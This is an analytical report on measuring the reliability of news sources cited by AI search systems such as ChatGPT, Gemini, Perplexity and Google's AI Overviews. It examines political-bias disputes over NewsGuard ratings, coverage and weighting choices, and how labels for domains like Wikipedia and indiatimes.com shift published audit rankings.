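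Most of the questions in Yang's data were about topics such as technology, sport and entertainment. When a system cites a left-leaning magazine for a film review, the magazine's leaning score is weak evidence of the answer's politics. A test of political bias should use questions on which the left and right disagree, and should also examine the content of the answers.

The suitable-pages baseline comes closest to what most users want from a search system, but it requires the evaluator to exclude unreliable outlets. If the raters judge conservative outlets more harshly than liberal ones, the baseline will contain too few conservative pages, and a system that returns too few of them will appear neutral.

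### The case against NewsGuard

The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* (June 2026) makes the most detailed recent version of this charge. NewsGuard gives the Free Beacon, a conservative publication, 80 points out of 100. The article compares NewsGuard's scores for Chinese state media with those for conservative American outlets. China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN each have 44.5 points. The Daily Wire has 49.5, One America News Network 22.5, Newsmax 20 and The Federalist 17.5.

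China Daily scores 24.5 points higher than Newsmax, and 22 of those points come from the criterion on false or egregiously misleading content, which China Daily passes and Newsmax fails. If NewsGuard also failed China Daily on this criterion, the site's score would fall to 22.5, the same as One America News Network's.

Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China Daily had not published false claims often enough to fail, whereas Newsmax had. He said that NewsGuard treats a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control over information may make some false claims in its state media impossible to disprove, but considered requiring clear evidence better than guessing.

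This concession is the critics' best evidence. Under NewsGuard's rule, an outlet benefits when its government suppresses the evidence against it, while American outlets report on events that rival journalists can investigate freely. China Daily and Newsmax could therefore publish the same proportion of false claims and receive different verdicts. This flaw makes comparisons between outlets in open and closed societies unreliable, regardless of anyone's political motives. It matters less when comparing conservative and liberal outlets in the United States, which work under the same conditions. Russia's TASS has a score of 15, so the flaw does not protect every state outlet.

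The Free Beacon's other arguments concern American politics more directly. The criteria require judgement, for example about which topics are important and what language is opinionated. One claim that NewsGuard counted against Newsmax as false or misleading came from a public safety consultant, who concluded from video that Renée Good had been driving directly at the immigration agent who killed her in Minneapolis. Analyses by the Washington Post and the New York Times contradicted him, but a rater with different politics might have called his claim a disputed interpretation of the video.

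NewsGuard deducted all 12.5 points for the handling of news and opinion from the Free Beacon's score, for advancing a conservative perspective without disclosing it. To apply that rule, an analyst has to judge whether an outlet has a perspective and whether it has told its readers. Raters may notice a slant more easily when they do not share it, so political leaning can affect a NewsGuard score even though no criterion mentions left or right.

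According to the Free Beacon, 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six donated to Republicans. This is a reason to check the ratings for bias, but not evidence that any rating is wrong. NewsGuard's written report on the Free Beacon had also cited one of the site's articles, about voter registration through medical software, as false. The Free Beacon disputed this and produced web pages that supported the article. NewsGuard removed the example without admitting a mistake, and the score did not change because the example had not affected any criterion.

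### NewsGuard's defence

NewsGuard replies that conservative outlets often score higher than liberal ones. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), filed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), points out that Fox News outscores MSNBC, the Washington Examiner outscores the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller outscores the Daily Kos. It also mentions that the left-wing site Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation and that a federal court dismissed the suit in 2025.

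Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, but NewsGuard's own pairs are open to the same objection, because either side can find pairs that suit its case among thousands of rated sites. Still, NewsGuard's pairs disprove the claim that it gives every conservative outlet a low score.

One detail in the scores the Free Beacon's article reports also helps NewsGuard. Under the current weights, every criterion is worth a multiple of 2.5 points except false content (22) and responsible reporting (18). The Daily Wire's 49.5 points and China Daily's 44.5 are therefore possible only if both sites passed on false content and failed on responsible reporting. NewsGuard thus gave a prominent conservative site and a Chinese state newspaper the same result on its two most heavily weighted criteria.

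Lühring, Metzler and colleagues offer a broader defence of NewsGuard in a study summarized in the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025). They analysed the ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and concluded that NewsGuard is unlikely to be biased against conservative outlets, either in choosing which sites to rate or in scoring them. The evidence for one of these conclusions is much stronger than for the other.

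The researchers checked NewsGuard's choice of sites by looking for news sites in the United States, Britain and Germany that it had missed. They found almost none with substantial traffic, and the ones they found did not lean systematically to one side. This search directly tests for one possible bias, in which a rater seeks out poor conservative sites and overlooks poor liberal ones.

In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high on average as right-leaning ones, and US sources showed a similar pattern. Lühring attributes the difference to the outlets, since small, strongly partisan sites tend to lack editorial procedures and transparency, and the US has many such sites on the right. The US average was 57 points, compared with 77 in Germany and Austria. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from NewsGuard's own assessments, which would look much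 the same if its analysts applied the criteria more strictly to conservative sites.

Lühring and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues' finding that NewsGuard agrees strongly with other lists. This agreement makes errors unique to NewsGuard less likely, but it does not rule out a bias that the raters share, for instance because they rely on the same fact-checkers. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Jana Lasser is an author of both.

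### The Federal Trade Commission case

The accusation of bias has also led to action by the US government. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts against conservative media. On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018 about its ratings, methods and customers. NewsGuard had supplied more than 41,000 pages by January 2026, when it asked the FTC to cancel the order, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

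The FTC's final conditions for the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, prohibit the merged company from using services that judge the truth of news reporting or outlets' adherence to journalistic standards. NewsGuard says that the FTC revised the terms after Newsmax complained that an earlier version did not cover NewsGuard. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* explains that the company may still use a list of excluded publishers if an advertiser directs it to.

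NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, alleging violations of the First and Fourth Amendments. It argued that the FTC was punishing it for ratings that officials disliked. Ferguson rejected this argument in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, writing that the investigation concerned whether advertisers and advertising agencies had colluded by using ratings to coordinate where they placed advertisements. NewsGuard was one of 17 organizations with outstanding demands for records, and some of the others did not rate news.

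In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand for records, saying that a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard argued that the settlement worsened its position because it imposed restrictions like those on Omnicom. Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless denied a preliminary injunction against the FTC. An attorney for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge found the company had not shown irreparable harm. The judge left NewsGuard free to apply again, and it appealed.

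The federal appeals court in Washington heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Its judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger conditions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No decision had been reported by early December.

The judges' ruling is unlikely to settle whether the ratings are biased. The hearing concerned harm, and the FTC's stated case concerns collusion, which would be illegal even if every rating were fair. NewsGuard argues in its petition that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased. An evaluator should not treat a win for either side as evidence about the quality of the scores.

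The case could still affect NewsGuard's ratings. By January 2026, the company's legal costs from the FTC's demand had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, which gives it a reason to avoid further conflict with conservative publishers. Ferguson notes that NewsGuard had not claimed any change in its behaviour. Researchers could compare scores from before and after 2025 to see whether those of conservative outlets rose more than others, and then check whether changes on the sites explain any difference.

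### Why a difference in average scores cannot settle the matter

Both sides often argue from the fact that right-leaning outlets have lower average scores. Critics treat this as a sign of bias, and defenders as a sign that these outlets are less reliable. The difference has two possible components:

Difference in scores = difference in actual reliability + difference in the raters' strictness

Suppose left-leaning outlets average 70 points and right-leaning ones average 40. The 30-point difference could come entirely from the quality of their journalism, or 10 points could come from journalism and 20 from raters being stricter with the right. Both cases produce the same averages, so rating more outlets would not distinguish them. Equal averages would not prove that the raters were fair either, because they might have been lenient with the less reliable side.

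The criteria can contribute to the difference even when raters apply them evenly. If many conservative sites are small and new, they may more often lose points for not naming an owner or writers, however accurate their articles are. The lower score would be correct for an evaluator measuring transparency, but it could be too low for one measuring whether a cited article is true.

Some reliability ratings also depend partly on political leaning. MBFC's credibility rating gives extra points to outlets near the political centre, so comparing it with MBFC's leaning labels would partly reflect this scoring rule. To study how reliability relates to leaning, an evaluator should use a reliability score without such points and take leaning scores from a separate source, such as DomainDemo.

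### Tests that could detect political bias

A better test would compare how NewsGuard treats left- and right-leaning outlets that make similar errors. For the criterion on false content, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Select left- and right-leaning outlets of similar size and age, and draw a random sample of articles from each.
2. Remove the outlets' names, logos and writers from the articles.
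3. Ask fact-checkers of differing politics to mark each important claim as supported, false or impossible to verify.
4. Compare the rates of false claims with NewsGuard's decisions to pass or fail the outlets.

If right-leaning outlets failed when 3% of their articles contained serious falsehoods, while left-leaning outlets passed with 6%, NewsGuard would be applying a stricter standard to right-leaning outlets. If outlets with similar rates of serious falsehoods received the same verdict regardless of leaning, the lower scores of conservative sites would reflect their content. Counting unverifiable claims separately would also show how much China Daily benefits from NewsGuard's rule on evidence.

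Such a test would take a lot of work. If 2% of an outlet's articles contain false claims, a sample of 200 would include only about four such articles, so researchers would need large samples or would have to pool many outlets. Removing names would not fully hide an outlet's politics, since its choice of subjects often reveals them.

Other criteria are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a site names its owner or labels its advertisements. To test the rule under which the Free Beacon lost 12.5 points, researchers could collect left- and right-leaning sites that promote a political view without disclosing it, and count how many in each group NewsGuard penalizes. NewsGuard's licensed data include the result for every criterion, so researchers would mainly need a fair way to select the sites.

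An evaluator who cannot run these tests can still calculate how much political bias in the ratings could affect a result. In Yang's data, right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any provider's news citations with a leaning score. Even if raters had wrongly placed all those outlets below the reliability cut-off, correcting the error would raise the share of reliable citations by at most 1.2 percentage points. The possible error is larger for systems that cite partisan outlets more often.

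This calculation fails if a developer has already used the ratings to filter a system's sources, because the system would never cite the outlets that were wrongly excluded. Skibinski told the Free Beacon that AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American news sites. Evaluators should still ask the developer which lists, if any, it has used.

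## Turning an AI system's citations into a reliability figure

Even a fair list does not produce a figure on its own. The evaluator still has to turn thousands of links into one percentage, which takes seven steps:

1. Extract every web address the system cites and record which answer it came from.
2. Follow redirects to the page's final address.
3. Reduce each address to a domain.
4. Decide how to treat subdomains and platforms that carry many publishers.
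5. Match the domains to the list and record the coverage.
6. Decide what to do with unrated domains.
7. Choose whether each citation, each domain or each answer counts equally, then calculate and report the figure.

Some of these choices can move the result by more than the gap between two competing systems.

### From links to domains

An evaluator must first decide what counts as one citation. In Google's Euro 2024 example, one sentence links to aljazeera.com and the other to both aljazeera.com and uefa.com. Al Jazeera gets two-thirds of the citations if every link counts, but half if each address counts once per answer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues count each address once in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. Counting every link gives more weight to the sources behind most of the text, but it also lets a system raise its score by repeating one highly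 rated link.

Redirects can hide the publisher, as with the links Gemini returns, which point to Google's own servers. Following a redirect identifies the publisher and shows whether the link is dead. Yang describes an audit of Microsoft Copilot in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai often found broken links. A dead link to reuters.com would still get the site's high score, so evaluators should count dead links separately.

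To find the domain, a program can use Mozilla's Public Suffix List, which records endings that many unrelated sites share, such as com.cn. Most programming languages have a library that uses the list. Keeping only the last two parts of the name works for en.wikipedia.org, but it wrongly shortens the Chinese portal sina.com.cn to com.cn.

One outlet may also have several domains. The Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper, uses both economictimes.indiatimes.com and economictimes.com. In Yang's audit, a link to the longer address counts as indiatimes.com, which has a low quality score, but economictimes.com has no score. The same newspaper can therefore lower a system's figure or leave it unchanged, depending on which address the system cites. A short table of alternative addresses for the most-cited outlets solves most of this problem.

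### Subdomains and platforms

Some lists rate subdomains separately. An evaluator should look up the full hostname first, such as economictimes.indiatimes.com, and fall back on the registered domain only if the list has no entry for the hostname. Looking up only the registered domain gives every publication on a shared domain the same score.

Platforms are harder to rate because a page's domain gives little information about who made it. A BBC report and a conspiracy video on YouTube have the same domain. An evaluator can look up the owner of each channel, which takes time, or leave platforms out and report how many citations they received. Yang puts social media in a separate category, so the quality results don't cover the 10% of citations that go there, and warns that it may be a particularly problematic route for partisan or low-quality information.

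Yahoo publishes its own journalism and republishes articles from other outlets, but in Yang's data yahoo.com counts as a single high-quality outlet. It accounts for 2.7% of the news citations from Perplexity's models. Leaving it out would lower Perplexity's share of high-quality citations only from 89.7% to about 89.3%, so an evaluator need not spend much time deciding how to rate it.

How a study treats Wikipedia matters much more. Yang counts encyclopedias separately from news, so Wikipedia has no effect on the quality results. Zhang and colleagues include Wikipedia's rating, and the site becomes the most influential domain in their audit.

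### How much a list covers

Coverage depends on both the list and the set of citations the evaluator tries to match.

| Audit | List | Citations or domains matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Lin and colleagues | News citations | 80.8% |
| Yang | Lin and colleagues | News domains | 71.5% |
| Yang | Lin and colleagues | All citations | About 7% |
| Aral and colleagues | MBFC | References in Google's AI Overviews | 18.7% |
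| Aral and colleagues | MBFC | Traditional Google results | 20.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MBFC | Domains cited by six AI search systems | 16% to 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MBFC | Domains in Google and Bing results | 18% and 9% |

Yang's coverage looks much better mainly because it leaves out the 91% of citations that do not go to known news outlets. It is also high partly because Yang used NewsGuard and MBFC to help identify news outlets, and the quality scores by Lin and colleagues, which cover 11,520 domains, draw on the same two lists. Citations to a small news site that appears in no list or directory would be among the 60.1% that Yang left unclassified and would not count as unrated news.

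The lists are small compared with the web. Zhang and colleagues collected 124,287 different domains, while Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has 9,850 active sources. Even if the search engines had cited all of them, MBFC would have matched only about 8% of the domains. The percentages in the table can be higher because the systems cite rated outlets more often and each system cites only some of the domains.

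*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025), an audit of conventional search engines, shows the same pattern with NewsGuard. NewsGuard had no data for most results and an even larger share of domains. Unrated sites also had lower scores on Open PageRank, a link-based measure of prominence. The paper nevertheless calls the coverage "more than adequate", given how many websites exist. The coverage may be adequate for describing prominent sites, but it gives no information about the quality of the others.

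Besides its averaged scores, Science Feedback offers a wider list of more than 700,000 domains, with scores predicted by a machine-learning model. Using that list would raise coverage considerably, but it replaces missing ratings with predictions that need their own testing.

Coverage can also differ between the systems being compared. MBFC matched 29% of ChatGPT's domains but only 16% of Copilot's, so a comparison of their average scores leaves out 71% of the domains ChatGPT cited and 84% of those Copilot cited.

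### Bounds for unrated citations

Most audits leave unrated citations out of the calculation. The result describes all citations only if the unrated ones are as reliable, on average, as the rated ones. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible results.

Suppose a system makes 100 citations. The list rates 40 of them, and 36 of those are above the cut-off. The usual figure is 36 out of 40, or 90%. If all 60 unrated citations were unreliable, the share would be 36 out of 100. If they were all reliable, it would be 96 out of 100. In general:

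Lowest share = coverage × reliable share of rated citations

Highest share = lowest share + (1 − coverage)

The gap between the two figures always equals the unrated share, which is 60 percentage points in this example and would be 81 for Google's AI Overviews. For all the citations in Yang's data, the high-quality share could be anywhere from about 7% to 99%, a range too wide to be useful. An evaluator with coverage this low should limit the claim to news citations or rate more sites.

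The extremes are unlikely because they require all unrated sites to be reliable or all to be unreliable. Reading a random sample of the unrated pages gives a better estimate. If 45 of 60 sampled pages came from reliable sources, the evaluator could estimate that about 75% of unrated citations are reliable, plus or minus about 11 points. In the example above, the overall estimate would be 36 + 0.75 × 60, or 81%.

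Rating the most-cited missing domains by hand is also worthwhile. Five of Google's 20 most-cited news domains have no quality score in Yang's data: 163.com, cbr.com, screenrant.com, sina.com.cn and livemint.com. Together they received 6.3% of Google's news citations. If coverage for Google is close to the overall 80.8%, rating these five sites would remove about a third of the uncertainty.

### Weighting by citation, domain or answer

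Suppose a system gives two answers. One cites nine Reuters articles and one page from an unreliable site. The other cites a single page from a different unreliable site. The reliable share is:

- 82% by citation, because nine of the 11 citations go to Reuters
- 33% by domain, because one of the three domains is reliable
- 45% by answer, the average of 90% and 0%.

Weighting by citation describes the typical link, and weighting by answer comes closer to what a user sees after asking one question. Weighting by domain describes the range of outlets the system draws on, but a site cited once counts as much as one cited a thousand times. This makes a large difference for OpenAI's models in Yang's data, where Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of news citations but were only two of the 707 news domains cited.

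Copilot supplied almost half of the roughly 2.18 million sources that Zhang and colleagues counted for the six AI systems, so it would dominate a figure pooled across them. Perplexity would dominate a pooled figure from Yang's data in much the same way.

None of these methods includes answers without citations. In the same audit, 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. A reliability figure for Grok therefore covers fewer than one in five of its responses, and the evaluator should report that share beside it. Weighting by answer also leaves out answers whose citations are all unrated, which are more common when coverage is low. If each of an answer's five citations independently has an 18.7% chance of being rated, the chance that none is rated is 0.813⁵, or about 36%.

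### Yang's quality results

Yang weights each outlet by how often it is cited. With a cut-off of 0.5, 96.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models go to high-quality outlets, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's.

These percentages must exclude unrated citations. If 96.2% of all OpenAI's news citations were high-quality, only 3.8% could be unrated or low-quality. But two unrated domains, as.com and rbc.ru, received 3.0% of the citations, and two low-quality ones, sohu.com and indiatimes.com, received 1.5%, for a total of 4.5%.

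Yang does not give the coverage for each provider. The bounds below assume that it is 80.8% for all three, so they are approximate.

| Provider | News citations | High-quality share of rated citations | If all unrated were low-quality | If all unrated were high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,643 | 96.2% | 77.7% | 96.9% |
| Google | 5,396 | 92.2% | 74.5% | 93.7% |
| Perplexity | 19,826 | 89.7% | 72.5% | 91.7% |

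The ranges overlap, so the ratings alone do not prove that OpenAI's models cite better news sources. But Perplexity would rank above OpenAI only if the high-quality share of unrated citations were at least 27 percentage points higher for Perplexity than for OpenAI, for example 77% against 50%. The order of Google and Perplexity is less secure, since a difference of about 11 points would reverse it.

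Yang's regression reverses the order of Google and Perplexity on quality in the simple percentages. After accounting for the user's country, the question and other variables, the high-quality share in Google's answers was 5.0 percentage points lower than in Perplexity's, and the low-quality share was 2.3 points higher. Yang nevertheless writes that the regression confirms the differences between providers.

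Unlike the simple percentages, the regression gives each answer equal weight, includes only answers to English-language questions, and counts unrated news citations in the total. Any of these differences, or the control variables, could explain the reversal. Publishing only one of the two analyses would make the ranking of Google and Perplexity look firmer than it is.

A fuller report of OpenAI's result could read: "News outlets received 19% of all citations. About 81% of these had a quality score, and 96.2% of the scored citations were high-quality. The high-quality share of all news citations is between 78% and 97%, depending on the quality of the unrated outlets."

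### One domain and Google's score

Google's answers cite indiatimes.com more than any other news domain. It received 4.3% of Google's news citations, compared with 1.0% of Perplexity's and 0.7% of OpenAI's. It falls below the quality cut-off in the scores Yang used, and it accounts for roughly two-thirds of Google's low-quality citations.

To see how much depends on this label, an evaluator can change it for every provider and recalculate. Adding 4.3 points to Google's 92.2% would be slightly wrong, because the 4.3% is a share of all news citations and the 92.2% is a share of rated ones. The evaluator first has to divide by coverage:

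Change in result = domain's share of news citations / coverage

For Google this is 4.3 / 0.808, or 5.3 points.

| Provider | Published result | With indiatimes.com as high-quality (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Google | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Perplexity | 89.7% | 90.9% |

Google would move narrowly ahead of OpenAI. This figure is approximate because it again assumes equal coverage. If coverage were 80.8% for OpenAI but above about 88% for Google, OpenAI would stay ahead. Either way, one label would almost eliminate the four-point gap between them.

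Whether indiatimes.com deserves a better label depends on what the domain hosts. The *India Times* page on Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) covers the news and lifestyle site at indiatimes.com itself. The Times of India, a large daily newspaper, publishes at timesofindia.indiatimes.com, according to the *Times of India* page of IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The Economic Times uses a third address on the same domain. MBFC rates the three sites separately.

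| Publication | Factual rating (0 is best) | Credibility | Failed fact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| India Times | Mixed (4.9) | Medium | None |
| Times of India | Mixed (5.1) | Medium | Four, according to its summary |
| The Economic Times | Mixed (5.5) | Low | Numerous |

An evaluator who treats "Mixed" as unreliable would keep the low label for the whole domain. One who excludes only low-credibility outlets would exclude the Economic Times and accept the other two. If a quarter of each provider's links to the domain went to the Economic Times, the second evaluator would get about 96.2% for Google and 96.8% for OpenAI, so OpenAI would keep its lead.

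Anyone can measure the proportion, because the conversations are public and the addresses show the subdomain. Google's 4.3% is only about 230 citations, which a program can sort in seconds and a person could check in an afternoon.

Changing a domain's label can also lower Google's result. The Hindustan Times, which received 1.1% of Google's news citations, has a high-quality label in Yang's data. But Media Bias/Fact Check's *Daily Source Bias Check* (2023) rated the newspaper's credibility as low, citing poor sourcing, propaganda and numerous failed fact checks. With a low label instead, Google's result would fall to about 90.8%. Google's result can therefore range from about 90.8% to 97.5%, depending on the labels of two Indian domains.

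These labels affect answers for users in India most. In Yang's regression, the low-quality share was 9.8 percentage points higher for questions from India than for questions from the United States. The systems may serve Indian users worse, or the scores may be less accurate for Indian outlets. Reading a sample of the cited articles would help to tell which.

Evaluators don't need to repeat this test for every domain, because changing one label can reverse the order of two systems only if the domain's share of rated citations differs between them by more than the gap in their results. With equal coverage, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Google corresponds to 3.2% of news citations. Their shares for indiatimes.com differ by 3.6 points, which is just enough for a changed label to reverse their order.

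### Wikipedia's effect on the audit by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used 55,936 queries to compare six AI search systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) with conventional Google and Bing results. About 13,100 of the queries were trending keywords that the researchers collected from Google Trends and X in July and August 2025. About 40,500 were related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 came from an existing set of controversial questions. Entertainment was the largest topic, with 27% of the queries.

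The researchers scored the cited domains with MBFC's factual ratings. To put these on a scale from −10 (worst) to 10 (best), they used the formula:

New score = 10 − 20 × (MBFC score + 1) / 11

The *Wikipedia* page of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives the encyclopedia a "Mixed" rating of 5.0, which converts to 10 − 20 × 6 / 11, or −0.9. Zero on the new scale equals 4.5 on MBFC's, the border between "Mostly Factual" and "Mixed", so the negative score means that Wikipedia is half a point into the "Mixed" range, not that MBFC judges it unreliable.

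MBFC's reasons for rating Wikipedia "Mixed" are also unusual. It found no failed fact checks and cites a study in which Wikipedia's drug information matched textbooks 99.7% of the time. It gave the rating because entries may be inaccurate or incomplete, as Wikipedia warns, and because readers can't tell who the editors are or what qualifications they have.

MBFC's current formula could hardly produce a 5.0 from these findings. A source with no failed fact checks would need the worst possible scores for both sourcing and transparency to reach 5.0 (0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10), or nearly the worst scores for both and a high score for one-sidedness, but MBFC rates Wikipedia as least biased. The rating dates from December 2024, just before the formula took effect, so it probably reflects an editor's general judgement.

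This single judgement has a large effect on the results because Wikipedia accounts for 32% of all rated citations in the audit and 41% of Gemini's. Gemini had the lowest mean and median credibility of all the systems.

The label can determine a ranking. Suppose Wikipedia supplies 41% of system A's rated citations and 20% of system B's, and both systems' other sources average 5.

| Score for Wikipedia | System A | System B |
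|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (MBFC's "Mixed", 5.0) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 6.4 (MBFC's "High", 1.0) | 5.6 | 5.3 |

System A ranks below system B with the current label and above it with the better one, although their other sources are equally good. Whether Gemini would also move up depends on its other citations and on how often the other systems cite Wikipedia.

Zhang and colleagues interpret Gemini's low score as a sign that source diversity improves credibility, because 62% of its responses cite only one domain that MBFC rates. The evidence for this is weak, since a response whose only rated source is Wikipedia scores −0.9, but one whose only rated source is Reuters would score highly. Recalculating the averages without Wikipedia would show whether diversity matters apart from Wikipedia's rating.

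A few domains also explain much of Bing's first place. Among the rated domains in its results, 28% of occurrences are bing.com, which scores 6.3, and 9% are cambridge.org, which scores 8.3. Together they contribute about 2.5 points to Bing's average. Bing often sends clicks on its results through its own addresses, so some of the bing.com entries may be redirects to other publishers' pages. If so, those pages were given bing.com's score instead of their publishers' scores.

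The paper's conclusion that AI search systems do not outperform conventional ones in credibility depends on Bing's score, because four of the six AI systems scored higher than Google but lower than Bing. MBFC rates only 9% of the domains in Bing's results.

### The effect of filling in missing scores

Zhang and colleagues had a category, such as "High", but no number for 51% of the ratings. They gave each of these outlets the average score of its category. The table shows the resulting scores if each category's average is the midpoint of its range in Media Bias/Fact Check's current methodology.

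| MBFC category | MBFC range | Middle | Score on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| High | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Mostly Factual | 2.0 to 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Mixed | 4.5 to 6.4 | 5.45 | −1.7 |
| Low | 6.5 to 8.4 | 7.45 | −5.4 |
| Very Low | 8.5 to 10 | 9.25 | −8.6 |

Assigning each outlet its category's average erases differences within a category and exaggerates those at its borders. Two outlets with true scores of 1.9 and 2.0 should be about 0.2 points apart on the new scale. If only their categories are available, they receive 6.4 and 2.4, a difference of 4 points.

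Such errors tend to cancel out when a system cites many outlets about equally often, but not when a few outlets supply most of its citations. If one outlet supplied 20% of a system's rated citations and its filled-in score were 2 points too high, the system's average would be 0.4 points too high. Zhang and colleagues report statistically significant differences between systems, so random variation in the citations is an unlikely explanation. But their test treats every score as correct, so it can't detect such errors.

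An evaluator can report the share of citations in each category instead of filling in numbers. Readers would then see that a large part of Gemini's citations are "Mixed", and could look up which domain is responsible.

### Merged categories in the AI Overviews study

Aral and colleagues use MBFC's credibility rating, instead of its factual one, to study Google's AI Overviews. They report that AI Overviews cite significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility sources than Google's traditional results. The comparison is well designed because it uses only searches that returned both kinds of result, so the questions are the same for both.

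The researchers merged MBFC's medium and low credibility levels into one group, which they called "low credibility". This group includes Wikipedia, which MBFC rates as medium credibility, alongside conspiracy sites. It also includes India Times and the Times of India.

Wikipedia's place in that group is especially questionable. As an old, popular and centrist site, it would get 7 points under the published system of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), despite its "Mixed" factual rating. Seven points is normally enough for high credibility, but MBFC limits some "Mostly Factual" outlets to medium credibility whatever their total, and it probably does the same with "Mixed" ones.

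If AI Overviews cite Wikipedia more often than traditional results do, their merged "low-credibility" share will be larger even if they cite conspiracy sites no more often. Suppose Wikipedia supplied 20% of the rated references in AI Overviews and 12% of the rated traditional results. Wikipedia alone would then add 8 percentage points to the difference in "low-credibility" sources. The researchers could test for this effect by keeping the three levels separate or by removing Wikipedia from both sets of results.

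Their weighting also affects what the result means. The researchers calculated the shares for each combination of query and country, then averaged them, so a search from a country with few internet users counts as much as one from the United States. The result describes how Google treats a fixed set of English queries around the world. To estimate what the average user sees, they would have to weight each country by its number of searches and add queries in other languages.

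## How results change with another list, date or cut-off

An audit's percentages apply only to the list, date and cut-off it used. Misinformation researchers tested how much these choices matter before anyone audited AI search. Some of their findings held with every list they tried, but their estimates of how much fake news people shared varied more than tenfold depending on the list.

### How far six lists agree

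Lin and colleagues compared expert ratings of 11,520 domains from six sources. NewsGuard had rated 8,178, MBFC 3,216, and Ad Fontes Media 283 in its free data. The Iffy Index listed 1,388 as unreliable. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) had compiled a list of 4,767 domains for *Social media sharing by political elites*. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated how much they trusted 60 sites.

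Lin and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculated the correlation between each pair of rating sources. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. At 0.86, one source's ratings account for about 74% of the variation in the other's, but at 0.32 they account for only about 10%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on which outlets are better than others. Individual outlets can still receive very different ratings. The last column of the table gives the aggregate rating that Lin and colleagues calculated from several sources.

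| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| HuffPost | Not published | 0.83 | Not rated | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
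| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Common Dreams, a left-wing American site, gets 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. An AI system that cited it often would look reliable on MBFC's ratings and unreliable on the fact-checkers'. A cut-off can also create a disagreement when the ratings are similar. Fox News's five ratings differ by only 0.13, but with a cut-off of 0.60 it passes on Ad Fontes's ratings and fails on the other four.

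For the same reason, two lists can rank outlets similarly and still give very different totals. The fact-checkers rated 80% of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes rated 29% of its sites below that score. Much of this difference comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites published fake or hyperpartisan news. But the fact-checkers were also harsher on some outlets that both rated, such as the Chicago Tribune.

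NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 has no special meaning on another list. An evaluator can find a comparable cut-off using the domains that both lists rate. If 35% of these score below 60 on NewsGuard, the matching cut-off on the other list is the score that 35% of the same domains fall below. This removes differences in overall strictness, so any remaining difference in the results comes from how the lists rank particular outlets.

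### How the aggregate rating works

Combining the six sources into one score required a rating from every source for every domain, but most of these ratings did not exist. Lin and colleagues therefore imputed the missing ratings, using a machine-learning model to predict each one from the ratings the domain did have. For example, Ad Fontes's free data did not include HuffPost, so the model filled in 0.73.

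The aggregate rating comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from one domain to another. This sum captures 68% of the variation in all the ratings, and the remaining 32% consists of differences that a single score can't represent.

The authors' checks support the method. Their simulations recovered missing ratings relatively well, and giving popular sites more weight hardly changed the correlations. Even so, anyone who uses the aggregate should know about several weaknesses:

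- **Most of the data are predictions.** Apart from Iffy, which only marks sites as listed or not, the sources could have supplied 57,600 ratings but supplied about 16,500. The model filled in the other 71%. The authors made several completed versions and kept the one in which the sources agreed most, which favours agreement.
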